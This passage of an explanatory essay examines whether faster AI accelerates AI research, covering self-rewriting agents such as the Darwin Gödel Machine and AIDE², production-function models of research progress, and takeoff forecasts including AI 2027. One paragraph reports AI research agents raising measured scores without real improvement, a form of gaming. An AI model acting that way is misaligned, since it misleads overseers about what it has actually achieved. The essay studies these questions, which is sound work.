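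Machines have since discovered learning rules that work well. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that worked out both what a learner should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. It developed this rule on toy problems, but the rule also worked reasonably well on Atari games, which are far more complex.

In 2025, Oh and colleagues followed this with DiscoRL. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes DiscoRL's learning rule as a "teacher", a neural network that takes in a player's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs what the player should have done and predicted. Many players practise on a collection of games, and an outer round of training adjusts the teacher so that the players score higher. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), on Atari and two other sets of games the resulting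 rule matched or beat rules designed by people.

This is learning to learn in a strict sense, and a faster computer finds such a rule sooner. But people still designed the outer training, and every game came with a score. *GREMLIN* tried to replace the games with 16 randomly generated environments. A computer can produce any number of such environments, but it is not yet clear whether they can produce a competitive rule.

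### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own program whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, an agent studies its failures and edits its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps every version that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a later improvement may build on them.

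After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and begun making several attempts and choosing the best. The new code also raised the score of a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

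In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. This suggests that learning to learn added something beyond ordinary trial and error.

However, the language model inside the agents never changed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that such a system's performance must level off if it has a fixed ceiling. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.2, later gains can total at most 0.8. The proof does not establish how high the ceiling is for a given model, and rewriting the code around a model can evidently improve performance a lot before reaching it.

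The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on its task being programming, since an agent that gets better at programming should get better at rewriting its own program. Getting better at poetry, for example, would not help it do that. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the part of the agent that improves it (the improver) editable too. They let the improver practise on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze it and gave it a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. In 50 rounds it raised the grading score from 0 to 0.63, while an improver without the practice usually made no progress.

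The practised improver had learned some of the habits of a good researcher, such as recording its scores and keeping notes on what had worked. In one note it observed that the latest version was accepting 94 percent of papers and concluded that an earlier change had "over-corrected". When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the improver part of the agent to the new task, they got almost the same gain.

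The score of 0 came from answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement was just learning the right format. Practice also made the agent learn faster, but it did not clearly raise the score the agent eventually reached. When both improvers could keep revising themselves for 200 rounds, the practised one reached 0.64 and the other 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

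*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that applied the method to AI research agents. In eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites of its research agent and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Every version had the same budget for each task, so the gain came from using computing better. The agent also cheated less, although nobody had selected for this. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which it raised the measured score without a real improvement fell from 55 to 32 percent.

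The human-designed agent had proposed all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test" to find out whether an improved agent would be better at proposing them. One of the improved agents and the human-designed agent each made three 50-step attempts to improve the same starting agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The improved agent reached its grade in about half as many steps, but three attempts each were too few to show a real difference.

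The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. It can change a model's training data, surrounding code and weights, and can revise its own policy for choosing between these changes. Liu and colleagues report that, from the same starting point, a revised policy gained 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the original policy. Over five rounds, the gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points. But gains shrank in later rounds under both policies, so the improver did not get better faster than the remaining problems got harder, as it would have to for progress to accelerate.

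### Experience that takes time to arrive

Faster learners still have to wait for slow data. Suppose each round of learning takes one day of computing and six days of laboratory work. A computer a hundred times as fast shortens the round from seven days to just over six. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes this kind of dependence in robots, where a change to the learning method has to be tested through updates that the robot carries out in the physical world.

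One reply is to replace the laboratory with a simulation, as *Hyperagents* did with its robot. This works only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and a fast learner will also find its inaccuracies. Another is to run many experiments at once, but that costs more and doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. Learning to learn is more promising here than speed. In the example, a system that needed half as many rounds would save far more time than one that thought a hundred times faster.

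Everyday use is another source of experience that arrives at its own pace. A model's weights usually stay the same after release, so only an agent's notes, tools and other code can carry lessons from one job to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on software problems. Liu and colleagues list several new tests comparing agents that keep their experience with the same agents starting afresh. These comparisons matter because an agent may remember the wrong lesson and apply it to every later job.

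### What has to be true

For speed to raise judgement, several conditions have to hold together.

| Condition | Where it holds today | Where it fails or is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The check catches mistakes that the system would keep making | Board games, formal proofs, thoroughly tested code | A model rating its own answers |
| The system sometimes succeeds | Problems near the limit of its ability | Problems far beyond it, unless easier ones lead up to them |
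| New and harder problems keep coming | Games against itself, some generated programming tasks | Fixed sets of questions |
| Results arrive quickly | Short computer experiments | Laboratory work, large training runs, everyday use |
| The lessons carry over to new work | Between some tasks that have scores | From tasks with scores to tasks without them |

Tan and colleagues counted 55 working self-improvement loops in 22 fields. For 53 of the loops, the field's usual check was a test or exact answer, a simulation, or the reproduction of a published result. None of the 33 loops they added in August 2026 was in a field that relies on laboratory instruments or expert opinion. Models already do well on exam questions in economics, history and philosophy, so a lack of knowledge is probably not what keeps self-improvement out of those fields.

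AI research meets the conditions only in part. A small training run produces a score within hours, so a fast system can practise choosing experiments and find out how well it chose. This may be one reason models have improved so quickly on TasteVal. But no score shows within hours whether a research question was worth asking. A system could still learn to choose good questions if the judgement it gains from scored experiments carries over, but the transfer *Hyperagents* found was between tasks that all had scores.

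## What does faster AI do to takeoff forecasts?

Takeoff forecasters have to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, which they usually measure with the progress multiplier. If a company makes as much progress in one month with AI as it would have made in five months without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier is usually much smaller than the speed-up in thinking, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run.

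### A simple model of AI research

Economists describe limits of this kind with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. Let L be research labour, which is the number of researchers multiplied by their speed and their quality, and let C be the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1. If labour and computing count equally and can replace each other fairly well, a common choice is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

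progress = √(L × C)

If researchers become 30 times as fast and computing stays the same, progress is √30, or about 5.5, times as fast. If labour and computing replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula becomes

progress = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

and the same speed-up makes progress only 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could no more than double it, because the experiments alone would then set the pace.

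Better research taste can raise that ceiling. A researcher who picks experiments that are twice as informative gets twice the progress from the same chips, so taste multiplies the whole result. The table sets the taste of the original researchers at 1.

| Speed of labour | Research taste | Progress if labour and computing are fair substitutes | Progress if they are poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
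| 30× | 1 | 5.5× | 1.9× |
| 1,000× | 1 | 32× | 2.0× |
| 1× | 3 | 3× | 3× |
| 30× | 2 | 11× | 3.9× |
| 30× | 0.5 | 2.7× | 0.97× |

The bottom row of the table represents a fast moron in charge of a company's experiments. If labour and computing are poor substitutes, research goes slightly slower than it did with people in charge, despite the thirtyfold speed, but if they are fair substitutes, progress still almost triples. So the fast moron argument requires both poor judgement and a bottleneck in experiments that extra thinking can't get around. The table keeps taste fixed as speed rises, which slightly underrates the machine, since a faster researcher can spend longer choosing each experiment.

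### Can thinking replace experiments?

There is little evidence on which formula is closer to the truth. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) relies partly on informal polls. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing, and the median answer was 60 percent of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading AI companies, where research needs more computing. With equal weights, the formula for fair substitutes gives 32 percent, and the one for poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, gives 18 percent. The estimate therefore counts against an elasticity as low as 0.5, but only weakly, because the poll included so few people and the adjustment to 40 percent was a guess.

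From this, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of a thirtyfold speed-up. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time. The two guess that this would cut the researchers' progress in each of those hours to about 22 percent of normal, making them about 7 times as fast overall (30 × 0.22).

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing alike, labour and computing looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest current models, the two looked like strong complements, which would make extra labour nearly useless without more chips.

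The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a company with plenty of labour can run many small experiments. If they often don't, it has to test ideas near full scale, and the largest models have grown about as fast as the supply of chips. Data from four companies can't settle which assumption is right, and none of those companies had anything close to 30 times its usual labour.

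*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the question through a thought experiment. It compares three companies with the same total amount of computing:

- An ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and engineers and one year to work.
- SlowCorp has 800, of middling ability, and one week. It has 50 times as many chips, to make up for the short time.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the best in the world, and 50 years. It has a fiftieth as many chips.

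AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than the ordinary company, since its staff would barely have time to look at one set of results before their week ended. The thought experiment suggests that they should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than the ordinary company.

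That inference is weaker than it looks, because a process can depend on its slowest part without gaining much when the other parts speed up. Counting only staff and time, SlowCorp has about 1/260 of the ordinary company's labour and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. The simple formulas then give these results:

| Company | Progress if labour and computing are fair substitutes | Progress if they are poor substitutes |
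|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1/16 | 1/130 |
| Ordinary company | 1 | 1 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 | 2 |

With poor substitutes, SlowCorp does terribly and AutomatedCorp still only doubles the pace. People's intuitions about SlowCorp therefore show that labour matters at present, but not how much a vast increase would help. The table also leaves out that AutomatedCorp's staff are much better than the ordinary company's. If they chose experiments that were five times as informative, AutomatedCorp would reach ten times the ordinary pace even with poor substitutes.

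### The AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. It has separate milestones for coding and research, so it treats speed and judgement more explicitly than most forecasts do. The last column gives the median time people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more computing power.

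| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: codes as well as the best engineer, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

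The superhuman coder is the forecast's closest match to a fast moron. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect its research taste to be better than that of only about a quarter of the company's researchers, so people would still choose the experiments. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast but progress only 5 times as fast, because the company still has to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

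If saving time were the only benefit, coding would have to take up 81 percent of the research process for a hundredfold speed-up in coding to make the whole process 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the gain to come from wasting less computing. With code ready almost at once, a company could give all its chips to its most urgent project and launch the next experiment as soon as the last one ended. It could also find bugs before a run started, stop failed runs early and redesign experiments to need fewer chips.

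The multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher comes from a chain of estimates. Speeding up everyone at the company 30 times gives a factor of 7. Adding 30 times as many researchers gives another factor of 3, and raising them all to the level of the best gives another 2.5. A workforce of copies would share blind spots, which cuts the total roughly in half, to about 26. The 2.5 draws on answers from eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median guess was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at their company was as good as the best person instead of the median one.

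Another method, which listed the ways such researchers could save computing or choose better experiments, gave a multiplier of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it felt too high. They are open about relying on intuition, but the choice of method matters a great deal when the results are as far apart as 26 and 417.

Starting from a superhuman coder, people without AI help would take about four years to build a superhuman researcher, but with a multiplier rising from 5 towards 25 it would take about four months. The median forecast for getting from the coder to superintelligence is about a year, with an 80 percent range from three months to more than 70 years.

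The forecast also covers the case that the fast moron argument is about. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 percent chance that the step from coder to researcher needs new science, perhaps because good research is so much harder to score than good code. People alone would then need about five years, or about one if the coder makes their research 5 times as fast. A machine with poor judgement could therefore bring forward the invention of one with good judgement, provided that people direct it and need more experiments. The speedup won't apply if they need an insight that experiments don't help them find.

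### Later versions of the forecast

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model*. In the new model, AI automates coding first and research taste second, before any intelligence explosion. Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the old model, largely because of smaller assumed speed-ups before that point. Early results supported a slower schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario on the things they could measure. They later revised this to about 75 percent.

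The group also changed how it predicts when AI will automate coding. The first version of the new model relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to start from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how long the uplift minus 1 takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three. Uplift is more directly relevant to the forecast than time horizons are, but it measures only engineering, so research taste has to be handled separately.

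### Does each improvement bring the next one sooner?

A high progress multiplier does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. AI could make research ten times as fast, but progress could then slow down as the easy improvements run out. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, progress keeps accelerating if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, with each advance coming sooner than the last.

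Here r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of its software doubles the research labour it provides, then effort accumulates twice as fast after each doubling. Each further doubling also requires the total effort so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

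| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 6,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 25 months |
| 3.6 | 39 percent shorter | 10 months |

The first and last values of r are the ends of the range that Davidson and colleagues cite for AI software, and 1.2 is the central estimate. Across that range, the same amount of progress takes anywhere from 10 months to 6,000 years, which shows how uncertain the forecast is. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating. The chance rises to about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 percent if AI and robots build the chips as well, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

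Running the AI researchers a hundred times as fast would divide every time in the table's last column by a hundred if nothing else held them up, but a process with r = 0.4 would still slow down with each doubling. Wasting a constant share of the work on bad ideas would lengthen the times without changing r. Judgement that improved along with the software would change r, because each new generation of researchers would waste less than the one before. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland use values of r from about 2.3 to 4 in their worked cases. They explain that these are higher than Forethought's central estimate because they give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI.

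Physical delays also limit the faster rows. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading new model takes about three months. With r = 3.6, the second doubling would take less than two and a half months, so it would have to come from much quicker methods that improve a model after its main training. Doubling the number of existing chips takes about a year, and building factories takes several.

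### Older doubts about speed

The economist Robin Hanson raised a historical objection in a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's ideas. Vinge seemed to expect progress to speed up as the processors doing the thinking got faster. Hanson pointed out that computer processors had become far faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Before that, progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the speed of the human brain stayed the same.

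One reply at the time was that the world's computers still had too little total power to make a difference. If their methods of solving problems were as good as people's, and they came to outnumber human brains by thousands or millions to one, progress might speed up a lot. This is a fair reply, but the condition that their methods match people's is about quality. Until recently, faster processors mostly did calculations that people had already decided were worth doing, so we can't infer much from their history about what faster researchers would do. Hanson added that the world had always had more new ideas than it could put into practice. His objection is still partly convincing, and it fits well with Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI produced much more code but few extra releases.

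The writer Kevin Kelly used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve most problems. In a 2008 essay, he argued that no amount of thinking about existing data would cure ageing, because a cure requires experiments on living bodies, which change at their own pace. His objection applies less to AI research, where most experiments run on computers and many finish within hours. It is much stronger against the idea that a software explosion would transform medicine or manufacturing just as quickly.

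In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, and cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But that is only about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period. That gives about five doublings of output for each doubling of input, so r can stay well above 1 even as ideas become much harder to find. Davidson and colleagues report roughly the same figure for hardware research.

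Thorstad's claim that better hardware does not bring an equal gain in intelligence is harder to answer. For example, exponential growth in computing has produced only steady gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Most estimates of r for software measure efficiency, or how much less computing a program needs for the same result, because researchers can count that. Saying that software twice as efficient does twice as much useful research requires a further assumption. If a thousand extra copies of a mediocre researcher are worth little more than a hundred, the estimated r could be above 1 while research slows down. The recent rise in TasteVal scores suggests that research ability has been improving quickly, at least on scored tasks.

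### What AI companies reported in late 2026

Evidence from inside the companies can now be compared with these forecasts, but it is mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved, but found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The simple model predicts that a large speed-up in some steps will have little effect on the whole when the other steps are bottlenecks.

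On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements do not necessarily conflict. As the article describes it, recursive self-improvement includes AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research by itself. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI help could also be a major reason for the latest gains without raising the overall pace. The pace may also have changed between the two statements. An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but the assessment was already more than a month old.

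METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

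The estimate is not very precise. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where a fast system with a good verifier should do best.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the central estimate is right, AI must be adding far more than twice the labour. Overall capability depends on both software and the computing used for training. If each used to provide half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because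 faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that the labour increase may now be about tenfold.

Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff reported a similar uplift, about 12 times, from the company's internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the calculated figure depends on the formula. If labour is a poor substitute for computing, and the amount of computing for experiments doesn't change, adding labour can make software improve at most twice as fast. A threefold speedup would mean that labour replaces computing better than that, or that AI has helped Anthropic get more out of each experiment. Either would count against the fast moron argument.

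The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts on 10 November, mainly because of the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

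They reached this by several methods, which give different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
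| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Most of the four methods use data from the same company, so they are less independent than their separate rows suggest. The model also gave the observed speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, so it may be wrong in ways that keeping only the runs that match the speed-up does not correct. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this, and had not reached a firm view of where the model went wrong.

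The earliest date also depends on the model's assumptions about AI judgement. In the median run that matches the speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That level of taste is plausible for choosing experiments with a clear score, where Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts, but much less plausible for deciding when to abandon an approach or whether a result is sound. If the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from fast, accurate engineering under human direction, its AI could have produced the same acceleration with worse taste, and would need to improve more before it could replace the researchers.
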